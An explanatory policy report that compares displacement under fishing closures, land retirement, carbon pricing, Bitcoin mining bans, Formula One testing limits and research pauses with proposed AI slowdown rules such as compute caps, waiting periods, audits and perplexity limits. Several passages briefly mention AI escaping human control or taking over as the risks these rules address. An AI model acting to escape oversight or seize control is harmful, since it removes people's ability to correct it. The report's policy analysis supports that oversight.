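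Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the finding and attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They point out that fishing also rose in other countries' waters and on the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had allowed for local sea temperature, which hardly changed their result, and a surge across the whole region should have appeared in their control area too. But El Niño moves tuna along the equator, so it may have affected the three island chains differently. The closure probably caused some of the rush, since fishing had diverged from the control area by late 2013, but the estimate of a year and a half is less certain than the satellite data make it look.

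Good fishing can easily look like a rush to fish before a closure. After the US government announced the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument off the east coast in 2016, tuna boats appeared in an area where none had fished at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* found that fishing had risen just as much outside the boundary. The boats had only two months' warning, compared with 16 in Kiribati, and the main squid and mackerel seasons fell outside those two months, so those fleets had no reason to rush.

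Fleets might also catch up after closures that happen every year. On Georges Bank in the north-west Atlantic, *Evaluating socio-economic and conservation impacts of management* found no significant difference in scallop fishing between the month before a yearly cod closure and the closure itself. Fishing rose in the month after the area reopened, but the rise was only marginally significant because fishing varied so much from year to year.

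Announcing a restriction can also reveal valuable information. Peru temporarily closes areas where boats are catching many young anchoveta. Englander (2023), in *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery*, compared the regulator's data with more detailed records from fishing companies to separate the effect of a closure from the effect of the fish being there. The closures increased the total catch of young fish by 48%. Captains learned from each announcement where fishing was good, so they fished there before the closure began and after it ended, and also fished just outside its borders.

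AI companies could respond to warnings in both ways. A company that expects a pause can bring a training run forward. It would have to take chips from customers or other research, whereas the Pacific fleets could send more boats from elsewhere. A company or government that explains a pause also reveals something about what it has found. When OpenAI restricted Astra because it might be able to find unknown security flaws, rivals learned that such a model was probably within reach. They would learn more from an order that named a dangerous training method.

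A rush before a restriction has longer-lasting consequences in AI than in fishing. Fish stocks recover when fishing stops, so if McDermott and colleagues are right, the Phoenix Islands closure made up for the rush before it in about 18 months and was a net gain after that. A company that rushes to train a model before a pause keeps the model and what it learned from building it, however long the pause lasts.

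### Where the boats went

Davies, Mees and Milner-Gulland (2017), in *Use of a counterfactual approach to evaluate the effect of area closures*, studied where French and Spanish tuna boats went after two closures in the Indian Ocean. One closed an area off Somalia for the month of November in 2011 and 2012, and the other created a permanent reserve around the British Indian Ocean Territory in late 2010. They used data from 2007 to 2010 to build a statistical model of how ocean conditions, practical limits on travel and habit affected where the boats went, then compared its predictions for the following seasons with what the boats did.

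The boats obeyed the Somali closure and mostly fished in the open parts of their usual grounds. Some Spanish boats went unusually far east, probably following tuna-attracting floating objects that had drifted out of the closed area. Near the British reserve, several French boats explored unfamiliar waters in the first season. In the second season, the boats fished largely where the model predicted they would have fished without a reserve, because ocean conditions had made fishing around the territory poor anyway.

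In a simple before-and-after comparison, that change in conditions would have looked like displacement. The same problem affects OpenAI's chip figures for August 2026. Davies and colleagues followed the fleet for only two seasons and did not measure how much the closures changed its catch.

Fishing boats often catch less when they have to move elsewhere. When a temporary closure to protect cod pushed Dutch trawlers into the remaining open parts of the North Sea in 2001, crowding rose by 28% in the first week and catch rates fell by 14%, according to *An "experiment" on effort allocation of fishing vessels*. How a boat fared depended partly on whether it had fished in the open areas before. The offset would have been 86% if all the effort had moved and caught 14% less, but some boats left the North Sea a month earlier than usual, so the offset there was probably lower.

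Displaced fishing can also do more damage in the areas it moves to. Dinmore, Duplisea and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of a large-scale area closure on patterns of fishing disturbance*, warned that repeating such a closure every season would spread trawling more evenly over the seabed and do more cumulative harm to the animals living there. They thought a permanent closure might be better because the boats would move only once.

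Researchers disagree about how much fishing disappears when large areas close. In *Global expansion of marine protected areas and the redistribution of fishing effort*, McDonald, Bone and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on ship-tracking data from 2016 to 2021 to forecast the effect of many proposed reserves. They forecast that worldwide fishing would be 3% to 38% lower than without new reserves, depending on the proposal. Fishing would decline outside the reserves as well as inside, perhaps because it would become less profitable. The forecast is a long extrapolation, because it covers reserves of up to 30% of the ocean, and fully protected areas covered less than 3% when the paper appeared.

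Global Seafood Alliance's *Sustainable Fisheries UW examines a recent paper* points to the Phoenix Islands as a counterexample, where tuna boats went elsewhere and the total tuna catch stayed the same. *Limited conservation efficacy of large-scale marine protected areas* simulated that closure, assuming that boats kept up their total fishing effort. In the simulation, the spawning stock of skipjack tuna across the western and central Pacific did not change, and that of bigeye tuna rose by 0.3%. This result depends largely on the assumption, which is plausible because the reserve covered only 0.6% of the region and left boats plenty of good alternatives. A very large closure may not leave as many. Kiribati has since reopened the area to fishing.

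An AI company can move chips between projects more easily than a skipper can move a boat between fishing grounds, though contracts and notice periods slow transfers between companies. Pretraining specialists who switch to RL have difficulties similar to those of the Dutch skippers in unfamiliar waters. The size of the closure matters in AI too, since OpenAI's researchers could switch to other models when only the most capable ones were restricted.

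### Land outside the programme

Since the mid-1980s, the Conservation Reserve Program has paid American farmers to take cropland out of use for 10 to 15 years, mainly where the soil erodes easily. Farmers can plough other land to replace it. If enough land is idle, crop prices may also rise and encourage farmers outside the programme to plough more. Economists call this new ploughing "slippage".

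In 2000, the economist JunJie Wu compared regions of the central United States and estimated that farmers ploughed about 20 acres of new land for every 100 they retired. The new ploughing cancelled 9% of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion. In the terms used for AI, the displacement share was about 20%, but the offset was smaller because the newly ploughed land eroded less per acre than the retired land had.

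Bucholtz and Roberts (2002), in *Slippage or Spurious Correlation*, argued that poor land could explain the pattern without any slippage. Farmers tend to retire their worst land, which also moves in and out of use more often because it is barely profitable. A region with a lot of poor land would therefore have both more retirement and more new ploughing, even if neither caused the other. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, added that Wu's data could not reveal slippage through prices, because crop prices rise everywhere at once and comparing regions would miss their effect.

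Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that the programme's rules contradicted this criticism and that a statistical test had not supported it. In a 2006 rejoinder, Roberts and Bucholtz disputed the use of soil erodibility in that test. They disagree with Wu about what caused the new ploughing, and more data of the same kind would not settle it.

Later work used other data. Fleming (2010) used satellite images of 1,053 counties and found less slippage than Wu had. Carey, in *The Relevance of Offsetting Policy Effects*, estimated how retired land affected the price of wheat and how that price affected planting, and put slippage for wheat at 8% to 23%. This estimate includes the price effect that Wu's comparison could not detect, but it depends on separating the programme's effect on wheat prices from everything else that moved them between 1980 and 1993.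 Most of this evidence is consistent with slippage between zero and about a fifth.

The programme also gets credit for some land that farmers would have stopped using anyway. Hellerstein's *USDA Land Retirement Programs* cites an estimate of about 8%. Readers similarly questioned whether Anthropic would have postponed its run anyway.

A retired field stays idle for the length of its contract, so slippage occurs only when farmers plant other land. AI companies usually keep their chips running when they pause training a model, which makes it much easier to move computing power to other work. This helps explain why other land replaced at most a fifth of the retired acreage in Wu's study, while other models took up about 85% of the RL chips withdrawn from Astra.

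Even when a restriction is compulsory, those it exempts can increase their activity. In 1995, the authorities closed the "Plaice Box", a nursery area in the North Sea, to large trawlers. Large beam trawlers cut their effort there by more than 90%, but smaller, exempt boats fished more. The plaice stock declined, though the exempt boats may not have been the cause. A rule that covered only the largest AI companies would similarly leave smaller ones free to do more, but they would need a great many chips to replace the largest companies' work.

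### Carbon leakage and a fixed total

Economists calculate carbon leakage the same way as leakage in AI research. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries emit 14 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 14% and the world emits 86 tonnes less. Emissions may rise elsewhere because factories move to countries without the policy or lose orders to competitors there. They can also rise because a country that burns less coal and oil makes these fuels cheaper for everyone else.

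Economists first estimated leakage with models of world trade. Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 such studies in 2014 and found that estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14% when a country did not also tax the carbon in its imports. Studies of what happened after countries restricted emissions have mostly found less leakage. In 2019, Naegele and Zaklan examined trade in manufactured goods after the European Union began charging for emissions and found no evidence of leakage.

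The models may have exaggerated how easily factories move. But the European policy also gave factories little reason to move, because carbon prices were low for years and many factories received their permits free. Trade data also would not show leakage that happens through fuel prices. The evidence for low leakage is therefore stronger for a partial policy with low carbon prices than for a strict one.

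An AI pause could also shift computing power by lowering the price of chips. If large companies stopped training for years and ordered fewer chips, the price would fall and companies elsewhere could buy more. A six-week pause would hardly change the price, because existing orders would stand. In climate policy, McDermott and colleagues describe a "green paradox", in which the prospect of strict rules later encourages companies to extract fossil fuels faster now.

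When total emissions are capped, a local cut can move emissions elsewhere without reducing the total. The European Union issues a limited number of emission permits, which companies can trade. If one country closes a coal power station, a factory in another country can use the permits the station no longer needs. Leakage within the system can then reach 100%, although total emissions never exceed the cap. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The European Union has weakened it by cancelling some surplus permits, so part of a local cut can now last.

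A cap on the total compute used for capability research would work the same way if companies could trade their shares. A company that paused would free its share for rivals, and its pause would slow the industry only if somebody cancelled that share. A tonne of carbon emissions does the same damage wherever a company emits it, but a chip-hour can contribute much more to dangerous capabilities in one company than in another, so trading could speed up AI progress even while total compute stayed under the cap.

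## What happened when computing and research were restricted?

Computers and scientists are easier to move than farmland, so limits on computing and research may be a better guide to an AI pause than limits on farming or fishing. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Formula One limits how much teams may test their cars, and the United States has several times restricted research that scientists or politicians considered dangerous or unethical.

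### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle about every ten minutes, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses these computers make per second. Computers in China produced about 44% of the hashrate in May 2021, shortly before the government made miners there shut down.

Bitcoin's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, nearly its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s. The June low probably exaggerates the fall, because analysts estimate the hashrate from the number of puzzles miners solve in a day, which depends partly on luck.

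| Country | Share in August 2021 | Share in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |

The United States gained the most. Its share of the hashrate rose from 10.6% in January 2021 to 21.8% in June, so its growth began before the ban and can't all have come from Chinese machines. In October, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the United States had taken the lead, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. Kazakhstan's mining peaked that month. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then interrupted it, and the government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered sites.

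The zero reported for China is misleading. China's reported share was back up to 22% by September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many Chinese miners had kept mining and hidden their location behind foreign internet connections. The August figures for other countries therefore probably include some computers that never left China. Germany and Ireland together had a reported 5% of the hashrate in January 2022, although nobody knew of any significant mining there.

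Mining recovered quickly partly because Bitcoin pays out about the same number of coins per day however many computers compete for them. Each machine that stopped in China therefore raised the earnings of the rest. By January 2022, computers outside China were providing about 148 EH/s, as much as the whole world had a year earlier. The price of bitcoin had also more than doubled between July and November 2021, which would have attracted new machines anyway, so it is hard to say how much larger the network would have been without the ban.

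China's ban on Bitcoin mining reduced mining there, but worldwide mining soon recovered. The ban may also have made Bitcoin more polluting, according to research cited by the Cambridge Centre, because many Chinese miners had used hydroelectric power for part of the year.

AI chips would be harder to move than Bitcoin mining computers. A mining computer works alone, so its owner can ship it anywhere with cheap electricity, while a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Export controls also limit where the best AI chips can go. A six-week pause, unlike a permanent ban, would give owners no reason to pay for shipping. The Bitcoin case is best read as an example of how fast computing can move when there are almost no obstacles.

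### Formula One's limits on testing

Formula One teams design their own cars and used to improve them by test-driving them almost constantly between races. Straw's *Does F1 still need in-season testing?* reports that 61 drivers covered more than 400,000 kilometres in tests in 2006. To save money, the teams agreed to stop testing during the season from 2009.

When Formula One restricted track testing, teams moved much of their effort indoors. The New Economy's *Winning formula* describes how they responded to earlier limits, in 2007, by upgrading their wind tunnels so that a model car could roll and pitch as if on a circuit. As the 2009 testing ban began, Baldwin (2009), in *Test ban puts F1 drivers on virtual tracks*, reported that drivers expected to spend more time in simulators. Saward concluded that for the big teams, the contest had moved from the track to the factory.

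Paddy Lowe, then McLaren's technical director, thought this would have happened anyway. McLaren had started work on its simulator in 1996, long before anyone proposed a ban, because a simulator allows more radical experiments than a real car. The ban still helped McLaren against its rivals. Ferrari had relied on driving round its own track at Fiorano, and in 2012 its technical chief admitted that the team was still catching up on simulation.

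The next limits were on wind tunnels. Some teams had been running theirs day and night, and a few had more than one, according to Formula 1's *How F1's new sliding scale aero testing rules work*. The limits cut this to 65 runs a week, and then to a standard 40 from 2021. The current rules, in *2026 Formula 1* (2026) from the FIA, the sport's governing body, divide the year into six periods and give each team an allowance for each. The champions get 70% of the standard allowance, and each lower place adds five percentage points, up to 115% for tenth place or lower.

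| Allowance per period | 1st place | 7th place | 10th or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| New car shapes in simulations | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Simulation compute (million unit-hours) | 4.2 | 6 | 6.9 |

The previous season's final table sets the allowances for the first three periods, and the current standings set them for the rest of the year. According to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*, McLaren began 2026 with the smallest allowance because it had won in 2025.

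A wind-tunnel run begins when the air speed rises above five metres per second and ends when it next drops below that. For simulations of airflow, the FIA counts compute with a formula:

Unit-hours = processor cores × seconds × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 3,600

A simulation that uses 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for ten hours takes 30,000 unit-hours, so the seventh-placed team could run 200 of them in a period. If its software became 20 times as efficient, it could run 4,000, but it could still test only 2,000 new shapes. The limit on new shapes thus restricts testing even when better software stretches the compute allowance. The rules still leave a gap, because the compute limit counts only the step that solves the airflow equations. Machine learning that a team later applies to the results uses none of its allowance.

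The FIA has also blocked many ways of moving the work elsewhere. A test by a contractor, or by any outsider who passes on the results, counts against the team's allowance. Each team may use only one wind tunnel in a year. It must photograph every run, keep the digital shape of every simulated car for two years, and let independent inspectors in. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from later allowances.

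The rules also include something close to an industry-wide pause. For two weeks in summer, nobody who designs, develops or builds a team's cars may work on them, except to prepare for the next race, and the team may not ask a supplier to do the work instead. But the testing period that contains the shutdown lasts ten weeks instead of the usual eight and has the same testing allowance, so teams can do all their usual wind-tunnel tests and simulations in the other eight weeks.

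According to Straw, Formula 1 cars were still improving at an incredible rate three years after the ban on track testing. Lowe considered the ban one of the sport's biggest savings because teams no longer needed a separate test crew. In Autosport's *What teams lose and gain from F1’s testing restrictions*, a former team engineer agrees that teams lost little, but regrets that few people now experience the camaraderie of test sessions, away from the pressure of races. These are insiders' opinions. Teams put some of the savings into simulators and better wind tunnels, which may be why the sport kept adding limits and, in 2021, capped teams' total spending as well.

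AI has no equivalent of the FIA, the governing body of motorsport. A racing team that rejects the FIA's rules can't compete in the championship, so it has nowhere better to take its engineers, whereas an AI company in a country without restrictions can still sell its models almost anywhere.

### The limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for medical research. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, but doing so destroyed embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still use private or state money to make and study new ones.

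Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting later citations of 16 important early papers on stem cells, treating each citation as a sign that someone was building on the work. For comparison, they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also came from an American breakthrough in 1998. Few laboratories could easily switch between the two fields, and no new policy affected RNA interference. If American researchers fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

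American follow-up work was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. The August decision can't explain most of the 2001 drop, because papers usually appear six months to a year after the research starts. Furman and colleagues attribute that drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put funding applications on hold.

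Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while others recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep the donor-funded research strictly separate from federally funded work, and some of its scientists ran two laboratories. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, which suggests that some Americans worked with partners abroad to get around the restriction.

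A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall effect. American researchers contributed to 34% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010, the same as their share in RNA interference. This can be reconciled with the fall that Furman and colleagues found. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers on these cells published by 2010 appeared in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the share for the whole period is little affected by the years in which the fall was largest.

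Vakili and colleagues also report that states provided $250 million for the work in 2007. Publications rose in states that had started funding it early and fell in states that provided nothing. State money probably didn't start the recovery, because the first grants came only in December 2005. Nearly 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with permissive rules. Some researchers in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them an opening. If the policy encouraged foreign research this way, Furman and colleagues' figures overstate how much American work declined, because they compare it with work abroad.

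Even a full recovery by 2007 did not replace the American research missing from the years before. The rule kept federal money away from new embryonic stem cell lines, which was its stated purpose. It did less to reduce the number of embryos destroyed, because scientists with other funding continued to make new lines. American researchers lost some ground in this field, while researchers in countries with more permissive rules expanded their work.

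The comparison's main weakness is that AI companies pay for their own research, so a limit on federal grants would hardly affect them. University laboratories also needed years to find donors and build separate facilities, while OpenAI could switch its chips to other models within a week.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, scientists led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, for example, or genes from cancer-causing viruses. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to its risks.

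The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, so researchers could still study less worrying DNA and improve their laboratory methods. Participants later recalled that scientists had generally respected the request, but most of the evidence consists of such recollections, which don't show how much work moved to other topics. The pause was easier to keep because the field was small and had almost no commercial rivals. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was founded in 1976.

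Work shifted more visibly under the official American safety rules of 1976. Two years later, teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group took its experiment to a British military laboratory because the rules demanded very strict containment for human genes. Genentech and its partners won the race by building the gene from chemicals, which largely avoided those rules. The rules affected which method succeeded and where the experiments took place, but scientists still made the insulin.

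The second pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. It also asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects. About half later received exemptions, some because they could help develop treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research.

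Scientists could continue other research on the same viruses, and the pause did not restrict foreign or private money. No good measurement exists of how much of the stopped work moved elsewhere. Probably little did, because the experiments needed high-security laboratories, depended mostly on government grants, and appealed less to donors than stem cell research did. An AI company that halts a training run has far more alternatives than a virologist whose only grant has stopped.

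### Nuclear tests underground

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from these tests had spread around the world and got into milk and children's teeth. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

All three countries already knew how to test underground, so they could switch immediately. The United States carried out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, roughly twice its average from 1951 to 1958. About 1,500 of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground. Fallout still dropped sharply, even though France and China did not sign the test ban treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

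The treaty therefore did a great deal for public health but little to slow the development of weapons. The work that replaced the restricted work was much less harmful. OpenAI's restriction on Astra in August 2026 had a partly similar effect, because it moved the model's training into more secure environments. That lowers the risk of theft or escape but does not make the resulting model less capable.

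The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, after the busiest year of testing up to then. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It had evidently continued to prepare tests during the halt, much as an AI company can continue its experiments during a pause.

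### How the cases compare

| Restriction | How quickly work moved | What was lost | Did the main purpose survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China | Weeks to months | Some months of growth | Partly in China, not worldwide |
| Formula One track testing | A season or two, with some teams already ahead | Little speed, many test jobs | Partly, with the help of further limits |
| Federal money for stem cells | Three to six years | Much American work from 2001 to 2003 | Yes for federal money, less so for embryos |
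| Recombinant DNA experiments | Little known movement | About seven months of a few experiments | Yes |
| Funding for risky virus research | Unclear, probably little | Up to three years of about ten projects | Largely |
| Nuclear tests above ground | At once | Almost nothing | Yes for fallout, no for weapons |

Work shifted fastest where a substitute was ready when the restriction began. Countries already knew how to test bombs underground, and McLaren had a simulator. Stem cell researchers had to find money and build laboratories first. Like McLaren, AI companies have substitutes ready, since they always have other models to train and more experiments to run.

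The permanent loss depended more on whether the substitute could do the same job than on how quickly people switched to it. A Bitcoin computer earns coins just as well in Texas as in Sichuan, so moving one cost its owner little beyond shipping and a few weeks of income. But a virologist who switches to safer experiments may never answer the original question. Smaller AI experiments fall between these cases, because only some of their results carry over to large runs.

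The two biology pauses held up best, but they were also the least demanding. Each covered a narrow set of experiments in a small field, and few people stood to make money by continuing. Formula One shows that limits can also work among fierce competitors, although its governing body took years to extend them from track testing to wind tunnels and then to computer simulations.

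## Which rules limit displacement?

Proposed AI rules, like Formula One's successive limits on testing, differ in how much they cover. They range from limits on a single training run to limits on everything a company does to make its models more capable, or on the capabilities themselves.

### A cap on single training runs

A government could ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. Inspectors would find this ban fairly easy to check, because a company can hardly disguise a job that fills tens of thousands of chips for months. They would mainly have to confirm that no data centre was hosting such a run.

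The cap doesn't restrict experiments, data generation or smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that these made up about nine tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Researchers would also find better algorithms worth stealing, and Lifland warns that China or other developers could get hold of them before the next permitted run uses them.

The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a short halt to large training runs can also come too early. A six-month halt well before AI becomes dangerous only postpones the period that Stein-Perlman considered most valuable, whereas a slowly rising cap could lengthen it. The extra time helps only if people use it well, because thieves also have longer to steal the models.

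### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but forbids it to use that model to make later models more capable until a set time has passed. Amodei wants Congress to impose one on every frontier company. As Lifland quotes the proposal, the period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei aims to distinguish the routine help that AI already gives its developers, such as writing code to filter data, from an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement.

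Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts alignment, security and safety work. Neither version limits chips, and a company can keep using its previous model as a research assistant. It loses only the new model's improvement over the old one, which is small for a minor update and large for a breakthrough.

Lifland reports that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All four figures are medians from very wide ranges. The first delay is roughly as long as the wait and the second about twice as long, probably because researchers with weaker assistants also take longer to produce the next model, which then has to wait as well.

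The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version, in which companies could internally use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so the public would learn sooner what AI could do. The rule would have its greatest effect if AI was speeding up research a lot, so people who doubt that it will would have less reason to object.

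To enforce any of these waits, auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as capability research. Anthropic currently draws that line itself. Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to a file of instructions for coding agents, which an agent can ignore. Auditors would also have to check that no unrecorded job was running the new model, and that the company wasn't getting the same research done through another company's models. So they would need an account of all the company's compute, even though the rule doesn't restrict any of it.

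### A cap on all capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such an account, which it calls "verified compute allocation disclosures", and a cap on the share of compute that a company may use for capability research. A company would produce the disclosures in four steps.

The company would first log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or program responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a model in use, it would show which model was running and whether the company later trained on the output.

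The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and classify the jobs, with AI systems doing part of the sorting and people the rest. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to define, but think its exact position matters little as long as no work outside it can speed up progress much.

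The company would then publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, giving the shares, the method and an estimate of the error. The report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Finally, an independent auditor would check the report.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the cap with an invented company:

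| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company also trains on some of its customer traffic. Counting that as capability work brings the total to 66% before the change and 20% after it. The starting point is close to Anthropic's actual spending in the first half of 2026.

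Experiments and RL count towards this cap, so the freed chips have to serve customers, be used for safety work or sit idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

A cut of about three quarters would set a company back by only a year partly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A company that gives up most of its compute therefore falls only a step or two behind, as ChinaTalk points out. The cap is also a percentage, so the limit rises as the company's total compute grows. If that total grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, 15% of it will equal 64% of today's total in a little under two years. A cap on the absolute amount would not loosen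 in this way, but it would be much harder on a growing company.

The cap works only if the audit is accurate. The basic method could not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, according to a supplement to Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) on the proposal's website. Extra measures might keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

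The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead set minimum shares of compute for harmless uses. For example, a company might have to spend 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would publish nearly all the code and results from it. The company could still do capability research under that label, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The drawback is that researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best algorithms, because they would then have to reveal those algorithms.

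### Adding a tax

felipecalerof combines three restrictions: a hard cap on each company's total R&D compute per year, a progressive tax on R&D compute below the cap, and a cap on single runs. The hard cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as an AI that escapes human control. The tax is for harms that grow gradually with AI progress and give society time to adapt.

In a hypothetical version, the cap is 100 units of compute. The first 40 are tax-free, the next 30 carry a 20% tax, and the last 30 carry a 100% tax. A company that uses 90 units then pays as much as 116 untaxed units would cost. Its last unit costs twice the normal price, so it will drop any research worth less than that. Small companies that use no more than 40 units pay no tax.

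A regulator who caps compute knows how much companies will use but not what the rule will cost them. With a tax, the regulator knows the cost per unit but has to guess how companies will respond. As AI research becomes more valuable, companies will also pay more tax. This reduces the pressure to get around the rule, which grows under a fixed cap, but it also means that the tax slows companies less and less unless the government keeps raising it.

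The cap on single runs is meant to stop a company from using its whole allowance for one giant run. It also offers some protection against false records, since a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of experiments. Companies that showed they could manage faster progress safely would get a higher R&D cap, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research.

felipecalerof acknowledges gaps in the plan. A company might split itself in two to get two allowances. The cap would also bind the leaders first, so smaller companies could catch up, and published research would still help everyone. The same essay also proposes a tax on the use of highly capable models, meant to slow job losses. This could work against the tax on research, which pushes chips towards serving customers, because it would make serving customers less attractive.

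### A limit on perplexity

Another option is to limit the result rather than the inputs. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

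Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

OpenAI tests how well its models predict the company's own program code, and a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

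A perplexity limit applies however a developer reaches it. If a company responded to a compute cap by finding an algorithm that needed half the compute, it could train the same model within the cap. Under a perplexity limit, the new algorithm would only bring the company to the limit sooner, whether people or AI systems had found it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus and considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Developers can also measure perplexity during a run and stop before they cross the limit, whereas they learn many of a model's practical abilities only by testing it afterwards.

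But perplexity only measures progress in pretraining. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from later training stages and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit near GPT-4's score would have prevented very little of it. A company that reached a limit now could keep improving its models by moving its chips from pretraining to RL. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover those gains.

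Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. Microsoft could report a score comparable to OpenAI's, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because the model uses the same tokens as OpenAI and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, so scores have a minimum above zero, but its value is unknown. As scores approach this minimum, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in ability, and regulators will find it harder to choose a sensible limit.

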